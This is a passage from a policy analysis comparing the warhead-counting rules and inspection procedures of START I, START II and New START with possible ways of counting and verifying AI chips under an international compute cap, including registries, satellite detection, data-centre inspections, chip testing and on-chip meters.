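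This last step assumes that military planners respond to the discount, but New START gave them only a weak reason to, because each deployed bomber also counted toward the treaty's combined limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Pifer himself expected the United States to keep only a small number of nuclear-armed B-52s and convert its other bombers to conventional use. The slowness of bombers is a better reason to tolerate the undercount than to expect it to make forces safer.

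Many defenders also compared the treaty with having none. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) conceded a "significant undercounting" of bomber loads but still supported New START. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that the United States was "much better off" with the rule than without any treaty, because without one, mutual suspicion could keep both arsenals large or start a buildup.

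That comparison is fair only if no better treaty was available. Russia's refusal to admit inspectors ruled out a real count of stored weapons, but it did not rule out attributing 10 or 12 weapons to each bomber, as Kristensen had asked about. The argument is therefore a good one for attribution in general but a weaker one for counting each bomber as a single weapon.

### The same argument for AI chips

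For chips, the equivalent rule would add up each party's stock at fixed conversion rates. At Epoch AI's rate of 2.3 H100s per TPUv7, a party with 10,000 H100s and 5,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips would have 10,000 + 5,000 × 2.3 = 21,500 H100-equivalents. The total would be the same whether the chips were training a model, serving customers or standing idle. Inspectors would not need to see what the chips were running, how much of the time they were busy, or the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

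Companies and governments guard all of these. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI and points out that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. A monitor who studied the cluster's network traffic and workloads could learn which sites support national security and how a leading laboratory organises its training. As at a bomber base, the things to be counted sit beside other secrets.

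A bare count would also reveal something, since Daley includes chip inventories in the information that could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power. But states have accepted comparable disclosures before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

None of these writers on AI argues for a conversion rate that all parties know to be wrong. Scher and Thiergart come close because they separate counting chips from checking what the chips do. They consider a registry backed by inspections of randomly chosen chips technically feasible today, but write that showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run "appears difficult". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) *Summary* (2026) of their report suggests that inspectors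 could count chips under an arrangement like START.

Under the procedure Baker describes, states would declare the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, and the operator would have to show them those chips. A treaty could apply a table of conversion rates to these declarations, although Baker does not propose one. Baker calls verified chip accounts helpful but not sufficient, and Scher and Thiergart treat the count as a first step towards checking how chips are used. The idea that a cap could rely on the count alone is an inference from the arms treaties.

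The argument about steering forces could also apply to chips, though this is again an inference. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a connection to the outside that is too slow for training across many groups. A treaty could give chips in such groups a lower conversion rate to encourage owners to install them that way. But inspectors would then have to check the networking, which would reduce the privacy that makes a simple count attractive.

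Better technology could weaken the case for a crude count. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install special hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes sensors outside the chips that would record power use and help expose large undeclared workloads. If such devices work and governments trust them, a fixed rate might be needed only until the devices are ready. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects the whole approach and calls it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" methods to AI.

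### How much stays hidden

All these arguments depend on the uncounted quantity having a limit that both sides roughly know. It was reasonable to assume this for bombers, because the aircraft were visible and, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out, the United States had learned a good deal about what Russian bombers could carry from 15 years of START I. The 36 bombers at Engels could carry at most 16 cruise missiles each, or 576 in total. New START's simple rule relied on knowledge gained under an earlier and stricter treaty.

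The United States could also respond if it turned out to be wrong. Pifer estimated that it could put stored warheads back on its missiles and deploy more than 3,000 within months.

Part of the error in a chip count would be limited in a similar way. Chipmakers publish each model's peak speed, so a party could calculate the most arithmetic that a declared stock can perform.

The undeclared stock is harder to bound. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown parties. From these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

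These estimates use public information, and governments could find out more through declarations and intelligence. But the estimates leave 22% of the world's stock without a named owner, and even an accurate conversion rate would not apply to a chip that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about new chips, because so few companies can make them that inspectors could follow each one from the factory. If that worked, the hidden stock could include only chips made before the treaty took effect, and it would not grow after that.

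## The case for counting what is actually there

People who agreed on little else complained that these counting rules let the treaties allow more weapons than their headline limits suggested. Norris and Cochran wanted much deeper cuts than START I required. Kristensen also wanted deeper cuts, and he urged both countries to ratify New START quickly so that they could start negotiating them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, convened a working group that opposed New START and published *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010).

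### Advertised cuts and real ones

American officials presented START I as a 50% cut. In 1981, the diplomat George Kennan had called for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their nuclear weapons of every type, and in Geneva in 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev adopted the principle of 50% reductions. By Norris and Cochran's estimates, the 1990 draft would have halved only one category, Soviet missile warheads. It would have cut total American warheads by about 25% and Soviet ones by about 35%.

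The United States had about 12,000 real warheads in 1990, and the treaty's limit was 6,000 attributed warheads. The 50% figure roughly fits these two numbers, but they measure different things.

A similar problem arose in 2010, when the White House described New START's limit of 1,550 warheads as 30% below the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200. The United States had counted the weapons stored at its bomber bases under the Moscow Treaty, but would count each bomber as only one warhead under New START. The Heritage Foundation called the 30% claim "false", citing a report by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that Russia could keep 2,100 warheads under the new rules, which is less than 5% below 2,200.

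Heritage's comparison wrongly treats the Moscow Treaty as having one counting rule, when each side used its own. The treaty also had no verification provisions, as Pifer pointed out, so the fuller American count of bomber weapons was a national declaration that Russia had no right to check.

Christopher Ford, writing for the New Paradigms Forum, calculated how far the treaty's count could differ from the real number of warheads. The United States had 786 long-range missiles and 60 nuclear bombers. With one warhead on each missile and 1,136 on fully loaded bombers, it would have had 1,922 warheads, but only 846 would have counted. Ford's example leaves out the treaty's separate limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. If the United States had met that limit by giving up 146 missiles, it would still have had 1,776 warheads, and only 700 would have counted.

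Heritage described a more extreme possibility, in which an aircraft full of multiple-warhead missiles might count as one warhead because New START had dropped START I's ban on putting intercontinental missiles on aircraft. These missiles would be fast, which would also undermine the usual defence of the bomber discount. Heritage cited a Russian article that recommended air-launched missiles, which is evidence of interest but not of a weapons programme.

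The critics also thought the headline figures misled the public. Norris and Cochran predicted "disillusionment and anger" once people understood START I, and Kristensen warned both governments not to "oversell" New START. But this complaint is as much about presentation as about counting, since a government could keep a simple rule for the treaty and still publish its own estimate of the real total alongside the treaty figure.

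Reductions eventually went much further than Norris and Cochran expected. By 2009 the United States deployed about 2,200 strategic warheads, compared with the 9,000 they had projected for 1998. The undercount allowed the United States to keep a large arsenal but did not require it to. Ford thought that treaties mostly record cuts that governments have already decided to accept.

### Verification as a pretext

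Norris and Cochran suspected that the discounts existed to protect weapons programmes. The draft START I treaty let the United States continue with the B-2 bomber, a new short-range missile for bombers and a new cruise missile. Most of the weapons due for retirement were old and would have left service anyway.

Their best evidence comes from submarines, where the US Navy asked for concessions that had little to do with what inspectors could see. One proposal would have excluded up to 72 missile tubes from the count because several submarines are always in overhaul. That many tubes would equip three submarines and carry 576 warheads at eight per missile.

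The Navy's request to count each Trident II missile as six warheads would also have spared it a real cut. At the existing figure of eight, Norris and Cochran wrote, it would have had to run a smaller fleet or fill six of the 24 tubes on each submarine with concrete. For a fleet of 21 submarines, the two approaches give the same total:

21 submarines × 18 missiles × 8 warheads = 3,024

21 submarines × 24 missiles × 6 warheads = 3,024

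The Navy would have given up 126 missiles under the first option, but kept them all under the second, which changed only the number in the rule. The negotiators did not accept the second option, and START I counted each missile as carrying eight warheads.

This shows that a military service tried to use the counting rules to protect its forces. The difficulty of checking bombs was real, since they are easier to move and hide than submarines. But the attempt is a reason to ask, for each discount, whether a more accurate number would have been harder to check.

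### Why one and not ten

Counting each New START bomber as ten or 12 warheads, the alternatives Kristensen suggested, would have required the same inspections as counting it as one, because the other side would still only have had to count aircraft. START I had already used ten for American bombers with cruise missiles. When a reporter asked Ellen Tauscher, a senior State Department official, to explain the choice of one, she replied that she wanted to talk about why the treaty was important.

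The table below compares the three numbers with Kristensen's estimates of the real totals, 2,100 American and 2,600 Russian warheads. It uses 60 American nuclear bombers and 79 Russian ones, Ford's figure for 2008. With ten warheads per bomber, the American total would have been 1,650 + (60 × 9) = 2,190.

| Warheads per bomber | American count | Error | Russian count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
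| 1 | 1,650 | −450 | 1,740 | −860 |
| 10 | 2,190 | +90 | 2,451 | −149 |
| 12 | 2,310 | +210 | 2,609 | +9 |

These results are rough because they combine estimates from different sources and years. Even so, either of the higher numbers would have removed most of the error without any extra inspections.

The best reply from the treaty's defenders is that the figure of one did not depend on verification. The US government's official commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, noted that an actual count would have given zero, and defended one as a "discounted" attribution for weapons too slow for a first strike. On this view, ten is no more accurate than one, since neither matches what is on the aircraft.

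A second reply concerns what the United States would have cut. To get from a count of 2,190 to 1,550, it would have had to remove 640 counted warheads instead of 100. Pifer expected it to make its cuts largely by taking warheads off missiles and storing many of them. Counting more warheads per bomber might therefore have left more empty places on missiles, and so more upload potential. It could also have led the United States to give up more nuclear bombers, since removing each one would have lowered the count by ten.

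The first reply is a reasonable defence of a discount, but a discount changes what the total measures. If a bomber counts as one because it is slow, the 1,550 limit is partly a measure of how threatening the weapons are, and comparing it with an earlier count of real warheads is misleading. The reply also does not show how large the discount should be. A negotiator who thought bomber weapons were half as dangerous as missile warheads could have counted each bomber as five or six.

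### The fuller count in START II

The United States and Russia had already agreed to a more accurate bomber rule in START II, signed in January 1993. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996) described this as abandoning the "deliberate undercounting" of START I. Article IV of the treaty counted each bomber as the number of nuclear weapons for which its type was "actually equipped". A B-52H counted as 20, a B-2 as 16 and a Russian Blackjack as 12. At these rates, the 60 American bombers that counted as 60 warheads under New START would have counted as 1,136.

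This was still attribution, because a bomber counted as fully loaded even when it was empty. But each side had to show that the number was right. Within 180 days of the treaty taking effect, each side would have exhibited one bomber of each type to up to ten inspectors, who would have had two hours to look at the weapons bay and the external points where weapons could hang. The host could cover the rest of the aircraft. Inspectors could make the same checks on other bombers during routine visits to air bases. A party that wanted to change a bomber's number had to give 90 days' notice and hold a new exhibition.

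Less than two years after signing START I, the same two powers had found a way to count bomber capacity in full without visiting weapons bunkers. This supports Norris and Cochran's suspicion about the earlier discount. However, the new rule still let each side leave up to 100 bombers out of the warhead count by assigning them to conventional missions. Neither side had to physically convert these bombers, and either could return them to nuclear missions after 90 days' notice.

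START II also weakens the argument that treaties must undercount slower weapons, such as bombers, to favour them. It counted bombers' weapons in full and favoured bombers by banning land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Air & Space Forces Magazine expected bombers to carry 1,320 of 3,500 American warheads under the treaty, or 38%, up from 22% in 1990.

Disputes over missile defence kept the treaty from taking effect, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 report on New START. Both governments were willing to sign an accurate bomber rule, but because the treaty never took effect, it provides no evidence of how well the rule would have worked.

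### How inspectors confirmed a missile's load

New START's missile count worked in practice while inspections continued. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required the owner of each missile and bomber to give it a unique, permanent identifier. The owner reported the identifier whenever the item moved or changed status. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that each of the ten annual visits to operating bases could check data that had required two visits under START I.

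A visit to a missile base went through these steps:

1. The inspectors landed and named the base they wanted to see within four hours. Within another hour, the host had to stop moving missiles there and stop any work on their warheads.
2. At the base, the host declared how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile, and the inspectors chose one missile.
3. If it was in a silo, they could use a satellite receiver to confirm that they were at the right one. They watched the silo from the moment its door opened and checked that vehicles going in or out were not carrying re-entry vehicles.
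4. The host could prepare the missile's front section out of sight and put a cover over each re-entry vehicle. The inspectors saw the covers beforehand, and the covers could not obscure the number of objects underneath.
5. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count the covered objects from no more than five metres away.
6. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, it had to satisfy the inspectors of this, and could use a neutron detector to do so.
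7. Finally, the inspectors could check the place where the host had prepared the missile, to make sure that no re-entry vehicle had been left out of the count.

The procedure gave an exact number without revealing the design of a warhead. Gottemoeller wrote in a 2010 article on New START's verification that inspectors had no right under START I to confirm the actual number of warheads on each missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* credited the change with ending START I's overcount of American warheads.

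Inspectors could also check how many weapons bombers actually carried. At an air base, the host declared how many nuclear weapons were on its aircraft, and the inspectors looked into the weapons bays of three bombers they chose. According to Inside Defense's *START Compliance*, Gottemoeller told a conference in November 2010 that these inspections were in some ways more intrusive than START I's. They had no effect on the total, though, because an empty bomber still counted as one warhead. The parties had agreed to let inspectors see the weapons on the aircraft, but not the much larger number in storage.

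### Serial numbers and tested performance for chips

The equivalent for AI would be to count every chip by its serial number and rate it by its measured performance. No source discussed here proposes this as a complete system, so what follows is an inference from the arms treaties. States could declare every chip and inspectors could check a random sample, as Baker describes. States could also report each transfer, as New START's parties did for missiles. Operators might not allow such close inspection.

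Performance would need a different check, because a serial number does not show how fast a chip is. The parties could run an agreed set of calculations on a few chips of each model and use the measured result as the conversion rate, instead of relying on the manufacturer's claimed speed as the American export-control score does. START II's bomber exhibitions are a close precedent, since examining one bomber would have set one number for its whole type. The parties could test a model again after any change that made it faster.

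Kristensen's argument about bombers is even stronger for AI chips. Inspectors who can already count the chips of each model could apply an accurate conversion rate without further access to data centres, because they can test sample chips elsewhere. They could buy samples of models on open sale. A party that makes chips only for its own use would have to hand some over, which it might resist.

The party in the earlier example, with 10,000 H100s and 5,000 TPUv7s, has 21,500 H100-equivalents if each TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. If tests showed that the rate should be 2.8, the total would be 24,000. Correcting the rate would remove an undercount of 2,500 without another visit to a data centre. The parties would still have to agree on which calculations to test, just as New START's negotiators had to decide whether a bomb in a bunker beside the runway counted as deployed.

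## How much access an accurate chip count would need

An accurate count of bomber weapons would have required inspectors in Russian bunkers. For AI chips, the access needed depends on whether the parties want to know how many chips exist, where they are, which models they are, how fast each model runs, or how much work the chips do. Satellites can help answer some of these questions, but others require measurements inside the machines. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

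### Satellites and public records

Outside observation needs no permission from the other side. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find large data centres through news reports, company statements, building and air-quality permits, and satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory by its combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation.

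The cooling equipment also allows a rough estimate of the number of chips. The researchers work out how much heat it can remove from the number and size of its fans. They convert this into the electrical power available to the computers, and then calculate:

Chips = power for computing ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

The overheads cover equipment that runs alongside the chips, such as ordinary processors and networking. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and used their model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

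Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, allows a factor of 1.5 for computing capacity at most sites. A site that Epoch AI puts at 100,000 H100-equivalents could therefore easily have 67,000 or 150,000. One reason is that satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Unless a company discloses the chip model, Epoch AI infers it from which chips the owner was buying about three months earlier.

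Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced most of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner but placed only 15% of the total in identified facilities. Cottier gives the same 20.2 million as H100-equivalents sold through 2025, so the total and the owner figures drawn from it are in that unit, not in physical chips.

The 15% figure is also out of date. It seems to come from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that 13 large American data centres held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Coverage reached 26% by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier, and 44% across 86 sites by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

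Coverage therefore roughly tripled in a little over a year, even though Epoch AI relied mostly on public sources. Governments with their own satellites and intelligence services could presumably find more. But Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites and warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's computing capacity.

Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They rely on a single open analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents,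 the monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, is far too small to find this way. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if their owners concealed them.

Outside observation would suit a treaty between parties that refuse all inspections, because it exposes almost nothing new. The parties could count each large data centre as having a fixed number of H100-equivalents per megawatt, much as SALT II classified silos by type. This would be the crudest form of attribution, ignoring differences between chip models and missing small sites entirely.

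### Production records and a chip registry

Factory records could replace these estimates with exact numbers, at least for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip from the factory to its installation in a monitored facility. They add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

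*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical methods for governing AI through its hardware. It rates a chip registry as "near-term", meaning the registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

A registry would establish how many chips of each model the factories had made and who had received them. It would mainly expose commercial information. Epoch AI currently has to estimate each company's share of Nvidia's sales, whereas a registry would show every purchase. Governments would also learn how quickly their rivals were adding computing power.

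Knowing who bought a chip is not enough to establish where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use. In its list of large sites, Epoch AI names the Emirati company G42 as the owner of the Stargate UAE data centre and OpenAI as its user. A treaty that capped each country's chips would need a rule for deciding which country's total includes the chips at such a site.

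The choice between counting chips by owner and by territory also matters for Chinese companies. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* on the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 to ByteDance and Tencent. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. A count by owner would assign all of these chips to China, while a count by territory would assign most of them to other countries.

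Chips could help confirm their own location. Ansari describes software that times a chip's replies to messages from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. He cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The other side would learn where each chip was, but not what it was computing.

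Sales records also overstate the number of chips in use, because chips take time to install after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. Between 21% and 41% of the 20.2 million sold might therefore not yet have been running. A cap on chips owned could use the sales figure directly, but a cap on installed chips would need further evidence from the data centres.

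The largest gap in a registry would be the chips sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI did not link to a named company, leaving on the order of a million, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Some of the chips that appear to be traced may also be misattributed, because Epoch AI's figures for China leave out smuggled chips.

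### Inspectors in data centres

Inspectors could visit the buildings to check whether the registry matched what was in them. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, and cites an earlier assessment that found no technological obstacles to periodic visits. He also says that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

How inspectors choose the chips determines what a visit can establish. In Baker's procedure, they ask to see chips from the declared list, which would reveal missing chips. But a party under a cap has more reason to hold extra chips than to lose declared ones. To find extra chips, inspectors would have to choose positions in the racks and compare the chips there with the list. None of the sources discussed here describes this second check, but it follows the same logic as New START's missile inspections.

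The number of chips to check would be manageable. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were undeclared, a random sample of 300 positions would have a 95% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only 0.1% were undeclared, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 positions for the same chance. These numbers hardly change with the size of the site, as long as the site is much larger than the sample. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus data centre had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026. One per cent of that is 7,600, so even a small percentage at the largest sites can be many chips.

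The number of sites is a bigger difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many of them do not specialise in AI, and the estimate probably misses some Chinese sites. Even so, visiting every large site once a year would take hundreds of inspections, while New START allowed each side 18 a year. Inspectors could visit fewer sites by choosing them at random, as long as every site had a real chance of a visit.

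Inspectors who could choose any rack would see much of the building. They would learn how the operator arranges its chips and how many it groups together, which is part of what Daley feared monitors would reveal about national security work. Operators could cover screens and cabling, as host countries covered re-entry vehicles during New START inspections. Operators would not have to show inspectors any software, data or model weights.

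An accurate count of the chips in a declared building means giving up some privacy, but it does not require access to the most valuable secrets. It would reveal nothing about chips in undeclared buildings.

### Laboratory tests of each chip model

Testing a few samples to set a chip model's conversion rate is less intrusive than entering a data centre, but the rate is useful only if the parties already trust the chip count they multiply it by.

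The United States already requires such tests for some exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on sales to China, a chip must undergo independent, third-party testing in the United States to verify its performance and security. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, a laboratory must check every shipment for total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of the links between chips, and memory capacity. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial ties to the exporter or the importer. The Commerce Department can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time.

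The policy was still in use in August 2026, when James reported that H200s were reaching China under American licences. In November the department placed new restrictions on sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). By early December there were no reports that it had dropped the testing requirement.

The export rule requires more precise tests than a treaty count would. It eases the review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000, and AMD's MI325X scores 20,800, so an error of 1% could put that chip on the wrong side of that limit. In a treaty count, an error of 1% in a model's conversion rate would change the party's total by 1% at most. A treaty could also require tests of only a few chips of each model instead of every shipment, unless the parties suspected that some chips differed from the samples.

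Other features of the American system would be harder to carry over to a treaty. The United States, as the exporter, approves the laboratories and relies on their results, while China has no equal role. Parties to a treaty would need a laboratory they all trusted, or would have to repeat each other's tests. They would also need an authority under less pressure to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pushed staff to speed up approvals. The report illustrates the conflict between promoting exports and checking them, though it does not show that any laboratory tested carelessly.

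Testing a chip on open sale would reveal little that a customer could not find out. Testing a chip that a company makes only for itself would be more sensitive, because rivals would learn from the results how good the design is. In either case, the laboratory would learn what the chip can do under test conditions, but not how much useful work it does in a data centre, which also depends on the software, the network and the task.

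### Measuring what the chips do

Unlike a cap on the stock of chips, other limits require someone to measure this work. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international control, four of which set numerical limits on the total operations in a training run, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Two of the four also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second.

A chip count could help to check a limit on computing speed. At the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second, 10¹⁹ operations per second equals about 10,000 H100s. At full speed, those chips would take a little over a day to perform 10²⁴ operations, but more than three years to perform 10²⁷. To check a limit on total operations, a monitor would also have to know how long the chips had spent on a training run and how close to full speed they had run.

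Cloud companies already hold some of this information. Ansari notes that their billing and maintenance records cover chip-hours, chip type, power use and network traffic, and he rates these records as usable now. He also cites software that identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy. Those results came from cooperative settings, however, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to mislead it. The records also leave out companies that run their own chips on their own premises.

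Measurements from outside the chip don't rely on the operator's records, but they have large errors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested one Nvidia chip model and found that power readings alone could, in the worst case, leave more than a machine's full declared capacity unaccounted for. With the most access and several favourable assumptions, the figure fell to about 6%. A party would therefore have to allow much more than a power meter for such a measurement to be reasonably accurate.

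A meter inside each chip would count operations directly. The H100 already has counters for this, but its designers intended them for finding faults, not for resisting an owner who wants a false reading. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security circuits to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so they would take up little space.

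The main difficulty is making such a meter trustworthy. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", his second-lowest category, and cites an assessment that noted that no working prototypes existed. He also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the companies had started in April 2026, when he published his review, the meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034, and most chips sold before then would lack them.

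Ansari thinks a treaty should aim for meters that show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because he does not expect any meter to be tamper-proof against a determined state. Even meters that meet this lower standard are not yet available. *Verification for International AI Governance* gave a more optimistic forecast that special hardware could be ready within a few years.

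A working meter would also expose more than a chip count does. Inspectors could see from its readings when an operator was busy and how much computing a project had used, even if they could not see what the project was. Although use is otherwise hard to measure, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can confirm that chips are idle by having the operator switch them off and checking that they stay off.

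### What is cheap to count and what is not

The least access that would give a useful figure varies greatly with the quantity:

| Quantity | Least access needed | What it would expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images and permits | Almost nothing new | Available now |
| New chips of each model | Factory and sales records, with a registry | Purchases and rate of expansion | Near-term |
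| Chips in a declared building | Random checks of racks | Layout of the data centre | Available now |
| Older chips in undeclared places | Intelligence and tracing of past sales | Depends on the method | No exact count likely |
| Peak speed of a model | Tests on sample chips | Little for chips on open sale | Available now |
| Computation performed | Secure meters in the chips, or close monitoring on site | How much each operator computes, and when | Years away for on-chip meters |

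States could therefore count new chips and identify their models accurately without seeing what the chips compute. They could also measure each model's peak speed with a few laboratory tests, and those tests are all they would save by using a conversion rate they knew was wrong.

By contrast, measuring chips' use and real output accurately would require either years of hardware development or monitors close to the machines' most sensitive work. To limit computation sooner, a treaty could treat every declared chip as if it ran at full speed all the time. All parties would know that this overcounted the work those chips did, since some chips are idle and none sustains its theoretical peak. The rule would resemble START I's practice of counting a partly loaded missile as full. Inspectors could apply it with only a list of chips and their tested speeds.

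## How much error a cap on AI chips could tolerate

The usual test of an arms treaty, which Milburn and Watman applied to SALT II, is whether each side can detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. Under this test, a count can be wrong as long as the error is too small to matter or is discovered in time.

American assessments of Russia's warhead numbers illustrate this test. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department could not certify that Russia had complied in 2024, and called its possible small excess over the limit of 1,550 "a serious compliance concern". But the department also had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, and it did not find that the violations threatened American security. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the department had similarly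 concluded that any Russian excess in 2022 was not militarily significant.

The department's public report does not give the size of the possible excess. One per cent of the limit would be about 16 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines by filling empty places, for a total of 600 to 700, or 39% to 45% of the limit. The United States could rule out a violation on that scale even though it could not rule out a small one.

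The test works only if somebody decides what counts as significant, and officials have avoided doing so. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, declined to state how many secretly deployed missiles would be militarily significant, replying that the other side had little military incentive to cheat. The committee would have preferred them to name the types and levels of cheating that mattered, ideally before the intelligence agencies published their cheating scenarios. Otherwise, officials could set the threshold at whatever level their monitoring could detect.

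Critics of arms control thought governments used the test to excuse violations. The Heritage Foundation's Soviet-era paper *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant. Its main examples included the SS-25 missile, which it said the Soviet Union had developed in violation of SALT II.

The number of hidden missiles was the hardest quantity to judge in 1992. American intelligence could count deployed bombers and missiles in silos and submarines "with virtual certainty", but it could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for missiles in storage. The Director of Central Intelligence could give only a rough upper bound, judging that the Soviet Union had not run a large programme to store "several hundred or more" undeclared missiles. Continuous monitoring of the factories that made rocket motors might have reduced the uncertainty. American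 negotiators had pressed for it but gave it up in return for concessions on the B-1 and B-2 bombers.

### How nuclear safeguards set a number

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has set figures for both parts of the arms-control test, the size of the violation and the time to respond. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks.

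Measurement error at a large plant can hide 8 kilograms of plutonium. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might produce 8,000 kilograms a year. A 1% measurement error would then be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The size of the error in the annual total depends on whether the individual errors cancel. Suppose the plant measures its output in 200 batches of 40 kilograms, each with a random error of about 1%, or 0.4 kilograms. Some batches will read too high and others too low, so the typical error in the annual total is only

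0.4 × √200 ≈ 5.7 kilograms

This is less than one significant quantity. But if the instrument reads 1% low every time, the errors don't cancel, and all 80 kilograms are missing from the accounts.

Inspectors therefore supplement measurement with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world, according to IAEA figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. These can help reveal that somebody has removed material even when the accounts are too imprecise to show it.

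The more serious failures involved secret facilities. According to Baker, an earlier version of the inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards. Measuring Iraq's declared material more precisely would not have revealed its secret sites.

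### An error budget for chips

The same reasoning gives an error budget for a cap on AI chips. The formula below is inferred from these arms-control and nuclear cases and is not part of any published proposal.

Suppose a treaty caps each party at L counted units. A party holds n₁ chips of one model, n₂ of another, and so on. The rule credits each chip of the first model with a₁ units, but its true capacity is c₁. The party complies if

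a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + … ≤ L

Its real capacity is

c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … = (c₁/a₁) × a₁n₁ + (c₂/a₂) × a₂n₂ + …

The ratio c/a is the real capacity a party gets for each unit of its cap. It is above one for an undercounted model and below one for an overcounted model. If r is the largest such ratio for any model, the declared chips have at most r × L of real capacity. A party would reach that maximum by using its whole cap for the most undercounted model.

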